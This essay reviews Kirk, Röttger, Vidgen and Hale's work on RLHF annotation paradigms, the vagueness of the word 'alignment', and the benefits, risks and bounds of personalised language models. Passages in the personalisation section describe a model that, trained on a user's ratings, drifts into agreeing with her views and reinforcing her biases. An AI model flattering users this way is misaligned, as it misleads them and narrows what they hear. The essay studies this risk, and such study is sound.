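# Paul Röttger and Hannah Rose Kirk on the meaning of "alignment" and on personalising language models

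## Human feedback and two ways of asking people to label data (to 2023)

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which word comes next. Prediction alone does not make it a helpful or safe assistant, so developers then steer its behaviour towards some set of preferences, values or goals. Researchers call this "alignment". In a group of papers from 2023 and 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott A. Hale asked which preferences, values or goals these should be, and whose. In one paper, they argue that people can agree on "alignment" mainly because nobody has fixed what the word means. In another, they ask what would follow if every user had a model fitted to them, and where the limits should lie. Both arguments build on earlier work about what to do when the people who label data disagree with each other.

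All four authors have ties to the University of Oxford. Kirk is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute and a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to her Oxford Internet Institute page. Röttger is a departmental lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Paul Röttger*. He was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, and he co-founded a content-moderation start-up that a larger company bought in 2023. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Large language models'* lists Hale as an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, lists Vidgen's affiliations as Oxford and Mercor, a company that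 supplies AI developers with expert raters.

The main statement of the personalisation argument is a 2024 journal article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues. According to its contribution statement, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale conceived the paper, Kirk and Vidgen wrote it, and Röttger helped the other three revise it. Röttger's larger contribution came earlier, as lead author of a framework for labelling subjective data. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) extended that framework to the data that developers use for alignment.

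### Training a model on people's comparisons

The standard technique of the period was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) describe the general procedure in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* as follows.

1. Developers take a pre-trained model, often after some extra training on good example answers, and have it write several answers to each of many prompts.
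2. Paid raters compare the answers. Usually they see two at a time, though some studies showed them four and one as many as nine. Most studies gave raters no way to reply that none of the answers was any good, which may matter a lot when the question is which answer is less harmful.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes an answer and returns a number, and training pushes the number up for answers that raters preferred.
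4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. Without it, the model can slide into odd text that happens to score highly.

In the common version of step 3, the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), then

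P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time.

If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model ends up scoring A about 0.4 points higher, and step 4 then pushes the language model towards A for everybody. The gap would be the same whether the raters formed two firm camps or each rater wavered and picked A slightly more often than B. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a real difference in values from noise, and no rater takes part in step 4 to point out such a difference.

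There are many variations. Some developers skip the reinforcement learning, generate a batch of answers and keep the one with the highest score. A few studies found that this worked as well or better. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, people write a list of principles and another AI model compares the answers. Human judgement still enters through the wording of the principles.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

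The feedback raters give in step 2 depends on what developers ask them to do. People who build hate speech detectors faced this problem before it came up with chatbots. A detector learns from posts that people have labelled as hateful or not hateful, and people disagree about many of them.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen, Dirk Hovy and Janet Pierrehumbert proposed that anyone commissioning labels should choose one of two approaches and state which they chose. Under the *descriptive* approach, raters give their own view and disagreement counts as information. Under the *prescriptive* approach, raters apply detailed rules that encode one belief and disagreement counts as error. The names come from linguistics, where descriptive work studies how people use language and prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should use it.

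Descriptive labels work like a fine-grained survey. A researcher can use them to find out who considers which posts hateful, or to estimate how many users would accept a given moderation decision. The main difficulty is getting a proper sample, because capturing the spread of opinion on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population. Few projects can pay for that. One team collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. There are also no correct answers to check labels against, so when two raters disagree, a researcher canneasily tell whether they hold different beliefs or one of them was careless. And if the researcher then takes a majority vote to get one label per post, as standard methods require, the result leaves out the minority views that the survey was meant to record.

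Prescriptive labels suit an organisation that needs one consistent behaviour, such as a social media company enforcing its content policy. Disagreement between raters is useful here because it means either that a rater misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. If the company publishes the rules, outsiders can also read them and object. But the rules are hard to write. Facebook's moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even a text that long leaves some cases to personal judgement. Somebody must also decide which belief the rules encode, and the rules may ignore marginalised people if they have no say in that decision.

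Röttger and colleagues hold that neither approach is better in itself. They criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because these datasets neither record an interpretable range of opinion nor apply one standard. They write that this describes most earlier work in the field. In their appendix, however, they judged only two of eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse to fit neither approach, although the makers of several others leaned towards one without stating it.

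They also ran an experiment with 60 UK-based workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned the workers at random to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful, but each group received different instructions.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
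|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines supplied | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable until one allows for luck. If most labels in a dataset are the same, two raters who label at random in those proportions will often match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

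kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The descriptive group's figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 67%, as one would expect if about four fifths of the labels were in one category. That group's agreement was only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the prescriptive group's was more than three quarters of the way.

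The control group got the same question as the prescriptive group and a one-sentence definition, which said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. Its members agreed with each other as little as the people who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts divided raters. Given only a short definition, people apparently fell back on their own views. If this carries over to language models, a developer who asks raters to pick the "more harmless" answer, with a sentence of explanation, is collecting opinions, even if the developer believes otherwise.

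The size of the effect may not carry over to other posts or tasks. The researchers used only posts from an older dataset on which the original three raters had split two to one, in order to provoke disagreement. The low scores would probably have been higher on a random sample of posts. The task was also a yes-or-no question about short texts, and it is much easier to write rules for that than for judging the quality of a chatbot's answer.

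High agreement is also not evidence that the labels are right. One rulebook might always count a slur as hateful, while another exempts people using it about their own group. Twenty well-trained raters could reach a kappa of 0.78 with either rulebook, but the two sets of labels would contradict each other on every post where the exemption mattered. Kappa measures how consistently people applied a rule, and the experiment did not test whether the rule was a good one.

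### Who gave the feedback

In a 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues (the four named above and Andrew Bean) carried these concerns over to language models. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and the language section of arXiv for titles with at least two words from a list that included "human", "value", "feedback" and "harm". The search ended on 17 February 2023 and found 175 papers, not counting duplicates. Two of the researchers read the abstracts and introductions and kept 57 papers that were about adapting language systems to human preferences or values and contained some empirical work. Searching the references of the papers found so far added 38, for a total of 95. Of these, 50 used human feedback to train large language models, and most of the findings concern those 50.

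Selecting the papers was itself a labelling task, and not an easy one. The two readers judged the same 70 papers and agreed on 82% of them, a figure not corrected for chance. They then discussed the cases and refined their criteria, which is the prescriptive procedure.

The feedback came from very few people. Almost all the studies used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and most used fewer than 100 of them. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, about 20 people supplied 80% of the data. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches, five people supplied half of the data. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or judging the results.

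Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) had already called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds*. The phrase is slightly unfair to the crowdworkers, who had no say in what they were asked and, according to the same preprint, worked to the narrow specifications of the companies that hired them. Whoever writes the instructions has most of the power, and the raters' own views shape the labels where the instructions leave gaps.

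The small size of the rater pool is better established than its effect on the models. Kirk and colleagues describe the raters as overwhelmingly US-based English speakers aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees, but only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce well, so the description rests on that minority. The review also cites a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and others as evidence that relying on crowdworkers gave models political and religious biases. In the earlier preprint, the group had described the same study more cautiously, saying that models with more RLHF training expressed more polarised views on subjects such as gun rights and immigration, and that the training conditions may explain this. The cautious version is better, because showing that the raters' identity caused the shift would require training the same model on feedback from different groups of people and comparing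 the results.

The review ends with five challenges, one of which is the unrepresentative workforce. Three of the others are conceptual. First, people do not share one set of preferences and values, and they generally agree on words such as "helpful" and "harmless" only while the words stay vague. Second, researchers use "preference" and "value" loosely, for anything from a taste in writing style to a moral principle, although a user may mind a clash of values far more than a clash of taste. Third, feedback can cover only a small fraction of what a model might be asked. A model that has learned from examples to respond safely to Holocaust denial will not necessarily respond safely to someone who denies that vaccines work.

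The remaining practical challenge is to turn an agreed value into something a rater can score. In the hate speech experiment, detailed rules worked well for a yes-or-no label on a tweet, but the review describes several teams that wrote detailed guidelines for comparing chatbot answers or summaries and still found low agreement. Other teams told raters to interpret the concepts as they saw fit, and could expect no higher agreement. Choosing the better answer means weighing accuracy, tone, length and caution in a single judgement, and it may not be feasible to write rules that settle every trade-off between them.

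This was published practice up to early 2023, and some of it has since changed. The review pointed to Direct Preference Optimisation, then a new technique, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers have also begun to hire specialists. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, Mercor gives AI developers access to more than 30,000 experts in fields such as medicine and law, who rate answers, write scoring rubrics and build training tasks. Mercor's recruitment listing *Researcher, AI Evaluation* tells applicants that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". Rubrics are prescriptive, so this looks like a move towards written rules, with professionals in place of casual workers. The raters may still not resemble the users, and the size of one supplier's pool doesn't show how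 many people shaped any particular model. The format of the feedback may have changed less. In December 2025, Kirk and colleagues wrote that developers typically still train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, although people use them for months.

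## The 2023 argument that "alignment" is an empty signifier

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, a workshop paper from October 2023, Kirk and colleagues extended their review's complaint about vague words such as "helpful" to the word "alignment" itself. They quoted statements of purpose from well-known papers, for instance that an assistant should be "aligned with human values". Hardly anyone would object to such a statement, but it is too vague for a developer to build from. A footnote lists what other writers have taken the word to refer to, including people's wants, motives, intentions and goals, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, norms of conversation, the avoidance of suffering, and the prevention of catastrophes in the far future.

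The argument has four steps.

1. People agree that AI should be "aligned" because the word is abstract, and each of them can read their own aims into it.
2. A developer can't train a model on an abstraction. Training needs data, such as ratings, comparisons or example answers.
3. To make the data, somebody has to decide which preferences, values or behaviours count and how to measure them.
4. The people who decide this, and the raters who interpret their decisions, bring their own views and interests with them. A choice of which values count is therefore also a choice of whose.

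Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers should report these choices. A developer who calls a model "aligned" without reporting them risks presenting the views of a few people as everybody's.

Steps 2 and 3 describe what developers do and seem hard to dispute. Whether Step 4 holds depends on the trait. Kirk and colleagues accept that an instruction to pick the shorter answer leaves very little room for a rater's politics. They cite a 1745 Polish dictionary that defined a horse by remarking that everyone can see what a horse is. They are concerned with words like "good" and "harmless", which people interpret differently. Step 1 is the contestable one, and there they borrow a term from political theory.

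### What Laclau meant

A signifier is a word or symbol considered apart from what it means. The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term "empty signifier" to explain how people with very different grievances come to act as one movement. *On Populist Reason* (Laclau, 2005) describes a regime, such as Tsarist Russia, that refuses many demands which have little in common except that the regime refuses them. One demand then comes to stand for the whole set, and as it does, its own meaning becomes less specific. In a smaller example, trade unions are the only organised force in a neighbourhood with racial violence, so they lead the campaign against racism. If this goes on long enough, "trade union" comes to represent much more there than bargaining over wages.

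In Laclau's account, a floating signifier is a word whose meaning rival camps compete to define. In the United States, supporters of the New Deal in the 1930s spoke for the "small man" against big money. After the Second World War, conservatives took over much of this language and turned it against the government and liberal elites. Laclau separates floating signifiers from empty ones in theory but admits that they overlap in practice.

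Kirk and colleagues make the important and correct point that an empty signifier lets one group's particular aims pass as universal. But they also call empty signifiers "terms devoid of meaning", a reading Laclau rejected. He wrote that a signifier with no meaning would be mere "noise", outside language. In *El significante vacío de Ernesto Laclau*, Ostiguy (2023) found six related meanings of "empty signifier" in Laclau's writings, which suggests that the term's own meaning is somewhat unsettled. Ostiguy stresses that such words only tend towards emptiness and always keep some meaning, and he quotes Laclau making this point in the 1996 book that Kirk and colleagues rely on.

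Kirk and colleagues also name no common enemy for "alignment". In Laclau's account, demands hold together because they face the same enemy. The harmful AI system that everybody wants to avoid could be that enemy, but some people fear insults and bad advice while others fear human extinction. They compete over which of these the word should cover, so "alignment" looks more like a floating signifier than an empty one.

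This matters because a single clear definition would refute the claim that "alignment" has no meaning. Laclau's own concept leads to the better question of which group's particular content has come to stand for the whole.

### Two decisions behind a dataset

To make the hidden choices visible, Kirk and colleagues add a decision about what to measure, which comes before the choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. A dataset is *broad* if it asks about general quality ("which answer is better?") and *specific* if it asks about named traits ("which answer is more honest?"). Under prescriptive labelling the developer defines terms such as "better" and "honest", while under descriptive labelling the raters do.

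The two decisions give four categories, and Kirk and colleagues sorted published work into them. Their examples include summary comparisons that Nisan Stiennon and others collected at OpenAI; the ratings for OpenAI's WebGPT; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers; and the comparisons that Yuntao Bai and others collected for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant.

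| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | Stiennon and others: raters pick the best summary, with guidance on coherence, purpose and style | WebGPT: raters judge how helpful an answer is, after a training video and detailed instructions |
| **Descriptive** | Chatbot Arena: visitors pick the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", with no guidance | Bai and others: raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness as they understand the words |

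Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers choose between broad and specific questions by asking how well they can define their aim, foresee the model's uses, and tell what the task requires. A developer whose model will only summarise fiction can probably name the traits that matter. One who is building a general assistant may do better with a broad question, because raters can then react to problems that nobody thought to list. But a broad question doesn't reveal why raters preferred an answer, and they may take shortcuts such as favouring the longer one. With specific questions, a trait that isn't on the list may get worse without anyone noticing.

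As with hate speech, the choice between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches depends on whether the developer wants to capture one belief or many. A developer who wants to personalise a model needs the descriptive approach, because the model has to learn the differences between people.

### The same split under four instructions

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A sets out the main arguments on both sides and leaves the decision to the user. Answer B argues that it is wrong because animals suffer, and mentions one objection. Ten raters compare the answers, and six choose A and four choose B.

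*Broad and descriptive.* The raters see only the question "Which answer is better?" The split is an estimate of how popular each answer would be among similar people, but it doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. Some may have wanted balance, some may have liked or disliked B's conclusion, and some may have gone by length. The estimate is also very rough, because ten coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in four. A developer who wants to know what people think should keep a record of the disagreement and ask many more people.

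In the specific and descriptive case, raters are asked "Which answer is more honest?" and nobody defines honesty. Six raters may feel that it is dishonest to present a disputed moral claim as settled, while the other four may feel that A dodged the question. Neither group has made a mistake. The developer has learned that "honest" may mean different things to different people, but would have to ask the raters for their reasons to find out what they mean by it.

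In the broad and prescriptive case, the raters again choose the better answer, but they now judge by guidelines instead of their own views about meat. Under these guidelines, a good answer to a contested moral question presents the main positions and recommends none of them. A is therefore correct, and the four raters who chose B were wrong. But the rule may have a gap, since B mentions an objection and the four may have thought that was enough. The developer should retrain the raters or rewrite the rule.

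In the *specific and prescriptive* case, the guidelines define the more honest answer as the one with fewer unsupported factual claims. If A contains one such claim and B contains two, then four raters miscounted, and the developer can find the claim they missed. This definition makes honesty checkable by leaving out most of what people disagree about when they discuss honesty.

A reward model trained on the raw votes would give the same scores in all four cases. Unless the developer records which instruction the raters received, nobody can tell afterwards whether the four dissenters held a different moral view or misread a rule. I think this is the best reason to use the framework, and it holds whether or not "alignment" is an empty signifier.

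### Many meanings, with a common core

Some definitions of alignment are quite precise. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Kirk and colleagues cite him in their footnote, under "motives". Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, which concerns its effects on larger groups or society. One can reject these definitions, but they have content and even specify whose goals count.

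The word "alignment" has several meanings, and people switch between them. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) adopts the strong form of the claim from Kirk and colleagues, describing alignment as "something without an underlying meaning", and then adds that different parties use the term for various goals and actions. Only the second description is accurate. Grietzer (2024), writing from within the field of AI risk, also argued in *The problem with the word alignment* that the concept creates bias and confusion, which is a more defensible criticism than saying it is empty.

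The practical conclusion still holds after this correction, because confusion about what a word means is reason enough to ask developers what they meant by it. The later steps of the argument also apply under a precise definition. A developer who adopts Christiano's definition still has to find out what the operator wants. If the operator wants "respectful" answers, somebody has to decide what counts as respectful, and the same four cells apply to that decision.

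Kirk and colleagues concede that people disagree less about extreme cases. They expect most raters to assume, without any instruction, that a model shouldn't seek to harm life or property. Similarly, almost everyone endorses the right to life in human rights declarations, but people disagree about what it implies for abortion. If so, "alignment" has a core meaning that nearly everyone shares, and the empty signifier argument applies to what lies outside it.

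How much this concession matters depends on what one wants alignment for. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control may think that the core matters most and that the dispute over eating meat can wait. Collin Burns and others at OpenAI took roughly this position in 2023 when they wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. For someone concerned with an assistant that advises millions of people on family, religion and politics, disagreements at the margins are most of the problem. The two views are compatible, but a dataset built for one purpose is weak evidence about the other.

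### Datasets that fit no cell, and a neutrality that is hard to keep

Many datasets fit more than one cell. Jeff Wu and others asked raters to judge the overall quality of book summaries, but defined coverage, coherence and abstraction so precisely that they even recommended the present tense. Kirk and colleagues place this work under broad and prescriptive and call it an edge case. I suspect the whole cell is unstable, because detailed rules for what counts as "good" soon amount to a list of specific traits. Google gave raters of its LaMDA chatbot a long definition of safety and also told them to use common sense. In a Stanford dataset, Reddit upvotes count as "helpfulness", but people upvote posts for all sorts of reasons, so Kirk and colleagues classified the dataset as broad despite its label.

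Some of these cases count against the framework and others show why it is useful. It exposes an inconsistency in a 2019 paper on training models from preferences, in which Daniel Ziegler and others described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away disagreement as "noise". It also exposes a misleading label in the Reddit case. But Kirk and colleagues give no figure for how often two people would sort the same dataset into the same cell, which is a notable gap in a method for documenting subjective judgements. They do describe their sorting as imperfect, and they intend the framework mainly for developers who are planning a dataset and know what they want from it.

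They also write that no cell is better than another and that they don't prescribe who should have a voice in developing language models. But they warn of "digital colonialism", in which the priorities of US technology companies and crowdworkers are imposed on the rest of the world as if there were no alternative. They think the danger may be even greater in the broad and descriptive cell, because a site that lets anyone vote looks open to all while a small, unrepresentative group has most of the influence.

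Most of this can be reconciled, because Kirk and colleagues are neutral about the cells but firm about disclosure. But disclosure wouldn't end what they call colonialism. A company could publish its rater instructions, describe its raters in full, and still ship the same model to every country. People in Lagos or Jakarta would have no more influence over the model's values than before. Anyone who objects to that outcome needs a view about who should have a say, which the paper deliberately does not offer.

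### Empty or too narrow?

Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) make what sounds like the opposite complaint in *The problem of alignment*. They object that developers and researchers define alignment too narrowly, as the imposition of a normative standard on a statistical model of language. They asked ChatGPT to edit fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and examined how it changed language that it treated as anomalous. An experiment with one model and one highly unconventional novel can only illustrate the point. Still, a model that makes Joyce's prose more conventional is applying a definite standard of good writing, whatever its developers meant by "aligned".

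The largest body of evidence comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four highly cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. By their count, 79% of the 94 neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% name no particular group whose values a model should follow. They cite the empty signifier claim with approval, but they argue that the field has a definite theory of value, taken from economics, and rarely states it. The theory treats values as individual, stable and measurable, and as something for a system to maximise.

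I would trust the direction of this finding but not the exact percentages. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback or building the "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, so it is unsurprising that the papers citing them rely on preferences. The labels are also not very reliable. Two people read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, with a kappa of 0.22, about the same as for the raters who gave their personal feelings in the hate speech experiment. Kappa runs low when most answers fall into one category, so it may overstate the problem, but the readers still disagreed about one paper in four. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%.

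The complaints about emptiness and narrowness are compatible if one reads Laclau correctly, because the vagueness of the slogan "alignment" makes it easy for one narrow practice to represent the whole. Smart and colleagues found that Anthropic's trio of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness dominates their sample, both as a guiding principle and through the dataset that Bai and others released. In that dataset, crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and other researchers have since used those interpretations to measure alignment with "human values". Some developers have resisted this generalisation. Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in any broader sense.

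Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, found similar vagueness in a different sample of 281 papers on language models and social norms or values, published between 2022 and 2025. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may well define their target in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to state the behaviour they are aiming for, the values, norms or moral judgements that make it desirable, their method, and the theory that justifies these choices. These requirements go beyond the four cells, since a developer can report that a dataset is specific and prescriptive without explaining why its rules are good.

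Varshney and colleagues offer another rival scheme, which divides the subject by what a model should acquire (knowledge, skills or behaviours), whether it should apply always or only in a certain context, and whether the audience is one person, a small group, a community or everyone. The question about audience fills a gap, since two datasets in the same cell may serve audiences as different as one hospital and the whole world. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, a 2026 article in the journal *Mind & Language*, disputes an assumption that all these schemes share to some degree, that alignment can be clearly operationalised. It also disputes the assumptions that alignment is all-or-nothing and mainly a technical problem.

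*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also uses a fourfold scheme that includes "prescriptive", but there the term refers to explicit rules that developers impose on the AI system. RLHF counts as "empirical" in this scheme however detailed the raters' instructions were, so the work of Stiennon, the WebGPT team and Bai all belongs to one category. In recent papers, "prescriptive alignment" may therefore refer to rules for the raters or rules for the model.

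## Personalised alignment and its limits (2023 to 2024)

If people cannot agree whose values a model should follow, a developer could adapt the model to each user's values. Kirk and colleagues explored this idea in the preprint *Personalisation within bounds* in March 2023, seven months before *The Empty Signifier Problem*. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 23 April 2024. The team expected companies to personalise their models anyway and wanted a debate about the limits first. Vidgen summarised their attitude in Oxford's announcement, *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), by Kirk, Hale and Vidgen, saying that personalised models "feel like an obvious win—but that's true only up to a point".

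Kirk and colleagues argue in the preprint that developers were already personalising models without admitting it, because a few crowdworkers and designers had shaped the early chatbots. They call this "implicit personalisation" and propose that developers openly fit models to the people who use them. The term stretches the meaning of "personalisation" a little, since a model trained on twenty people's ratings follows a blend of their views and may suit none of them. But it is a useful reminder that the standard model isn't neutral, since a user who turns down personalisation still gets a model that other people have shaped.

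They gave five reasons to expect explicit personalisation soon. People were used to personalised search results and news feeds, researchers had worked on personalised language systems for a decade, and the techniques for learning from feedback existed. Developers were also adapting models for special purposes, with over 140,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Companies had announced plans too. OpenAI wanted to give users more control over ChatGPT's defaults, and the far-right platform Gab wanted to train a "Christian LLM". The Hugging Face figure is weak evidence, because most such models are adapted to a field like law or medicine, and the preprint distinguishes this from fitting a model to one person. But the forecast was right, as ChatGPT could remember details from earlier conversations by the time the article came out.

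### What it means to condition on the user

A language model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the words before it:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w_<T)

Here w_<T stands for all the words before the last one. In the article, Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment as adapting a model's outputs to an individual user, so that each factor also depends on who that user is:

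p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

To illustrate with invented numbers, a general model completing "The bride wore" might give "white" a probability of 60% and "red" 5%. For a user planning a Hindu wedding in Jaipur, the two figures might be reversed. The example matters to the group because WebGPT, when asked what a wedding looks like, answered with mostly Western and American references.

The system can learn about the wedding in two ways. The user may tell it, upload her plans or rate its answers, which are explicit signals. Or it may guess from her surname and the way she writes, which are implicit signals. A guess can be wrong, and even a correct one puts her in a category she didn't choose. (This use of "implicit" differs from the preprint's, where the word described models fitted to crowdworkers.)

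The formula is less precise than it looks. If a company stores a user's profile and pastes it into every prompt, the profile is already part of the earlier words, and U_i adds nothing to the formula. The definition therefore covers a wide range of systems, from one saved sentence of instructions to a model retrained on one person's ratings. It does exclude choosing a ready-made model from a marketplace, which Kirk and colleagues compare to buying a suit off the rack instead of having one tailored. The definition does not require the result to be good for the user, and they say that a personalised model may do things its user would not endorse on reflection.

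The preprint separates three ways a model can adapt to a user. If a vegetarian asks for recipes, a model that adapts its *knowledge* of her leaves out bacon, and one that adapts to her *style* preferences keeps the recipes short if she likes them that way. A model that adapts to her *values* answers from her moral outlook when she asks whether eating meat is wrong. Few people would object to the first two, but they can lead to the third. A model that remembers she is vegetarian may start to agree with her about the ethics of meat without anyone having asked it to.

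### Twenty benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues compiled their list from existing catalogues of AI harms, research on social media and recommender systems, and studies that steered language models. The rows below pair benefits with risks, as they did, and the two often have the same cause.

| | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a result | Effort: unpaid work giving feedback |
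| | Usefulness: answers that fit the user's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and excessive use |
| | Respect for values: room for different beliefs | Bias reinforcement: existing views harden |
| | Autonomy: control over the model's behaviour | Essentialism and profiling: crude assumptions about who someone is |
| | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: unhealthy attachment, oversharing |
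| | | Privacy: more personal data collected |
| **Societal** | Inclusion: better service for neglected dialects and disabilities | Access disparities: some people can't get or afford it |
| | Diversity: no single culture as the default | Polarisation: fewer shared reference points |
| | Participation: more people shape AI | Malicious use: fraud, propaganda, abuse at scale |
| | Labour productivity | Labour displacement |
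| | | Environmental harms |

They did not rank the entries by likelihood or severity, so the table's eleven risks and nine benefits don't show that the risks outweigh the benefits. Some benefits are also only loosely related to the risks they are paired with. Usefulness can cause dependency, for example, but participation does not cause fraud in the same way.

A tutor that remembers what a student has understood can start each lesson in the right place. The student gets more from each session and comes back more often, which gives the system more information and improves the fit again. After a year, a new tutor, human or artificial, would have to start from nothing. The student can become dependent in this way even when the product works as intended. A company that earns money from time spent in its app also has a reason to encourage the habit, as social media companies did with their feeds.

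"Dependency" covers two separate problems, since someone may use an assistant too much or may use it sparingly but believe whatever it says. Time limits would help only with overuse, while clearer statements of uncertainty might help with excessive trust. The article's evidence comes mainly from internet addiction, social media and other AI tools, with some early discussion of "ChatGPT addiction". This is enough to take the risk seriously but not to estimate its size.

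**Respect for values, bias reinforcement and polarisation.** The harm begins with a reasonable preference. For example, a religious user who is tired of secular assumptions gives higher ratings to answers that share her outlook. She can only rate the answers she sees, which recommender system researchers call the missing ratings problem. As the model shifts towards her outlook, she sees fewer answers that might have changed her mind.

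A mild preference may be enough to set this off. Suppose she picks an agreeable answer over a balanced one 60% of the time, and a developer trains a reward model only on her choices. The reward model then scores the agreeable answer about 0.4 points higher. If the language model starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often, training pushes the odds of an agreeable answer towards e^(0.4/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. With β = 1, the model agrees with her about 60% of the time, which matches her preference. With β = 0.1, it agrees about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the developer's settings can matter more than the user's wishes.

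It is harder to establish that effects on individual users extend to society. Kirk and colleagues argue that people who mostly meet agreeable opinions overestimate how popular those opinions are, and that a society of such people loses common ground. They partly rely on a 2017 study by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, which they cite as showing that segregated social networks drove voting preferences in the 2016 US election. This overstates the study's finding, which was that people with segregated networks were more inclined to believe stories favouring their own candidate. The finding leaves open whether anyone's vote changed. Separately biased assistants could also influence their users in many different directions, and it is unclear whether this would produce two hostile camps or just a lot of eccentric opinions.

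### Law, provider, user

To keep the benefits and limit the risks, the preprint divides decisions between three tiers.

1. *Immutable restrictions* cover content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block it.
2. *Optional restrictions and requirements* reflect the values of the companies involved. Either the model provider or a company that builds an application on the model can set them.
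3. *Tailored requirements* are the user's own choices about how the model should respond.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. If the model provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither an application built on the model nor a user's personalisation can restore it. The model's response should also depend on which tier sets the restriction. It should usually refuse a request for illegal content, but it might give a warning or offer support when a request touches a company's optional rule.

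The article keeps this order but changes some of the substance. The tiers become "formal regulatory bounds", "discretionary organisational bounds" and a "zone of personalised alignment", and a diagram adds the frontier of what models can do. The user's zone is whatever is technically possible, legal and acceptable to the company. Because companies set different rules, the size of the zone depends on which company's product a person uses.

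The preprint also suggested that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism. The article leaves the political limit to each developer, so one may allow far-right or far-left values while another allows only centrist ones. The article's account of the tiers also concentrates on what models may not do, and omits the preprint's discussion of requirements, which are things a model must do whatever the user prefers. This is a loss, because requirements would address several of the risks in the table better than prohibitions.

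### A user who wants a partisan assistant

A user might ask for an assistant that always argues from one side of politics, such as in favour of lower taxes and a smaller state.

In a country with free speech, the law allows a partisan assistant, but a law against incitement would still apply if the assistant began calling for violence against opponents, whatever the user's settings. The model provider may then allow any lawful opinion, or it may refuse to build partisan assistants at all. If it allows them, a company that uses the model in a school homework app can still forbid them there. The user can choose the assistant's side, tone and favourite economists only if both companies allow it.

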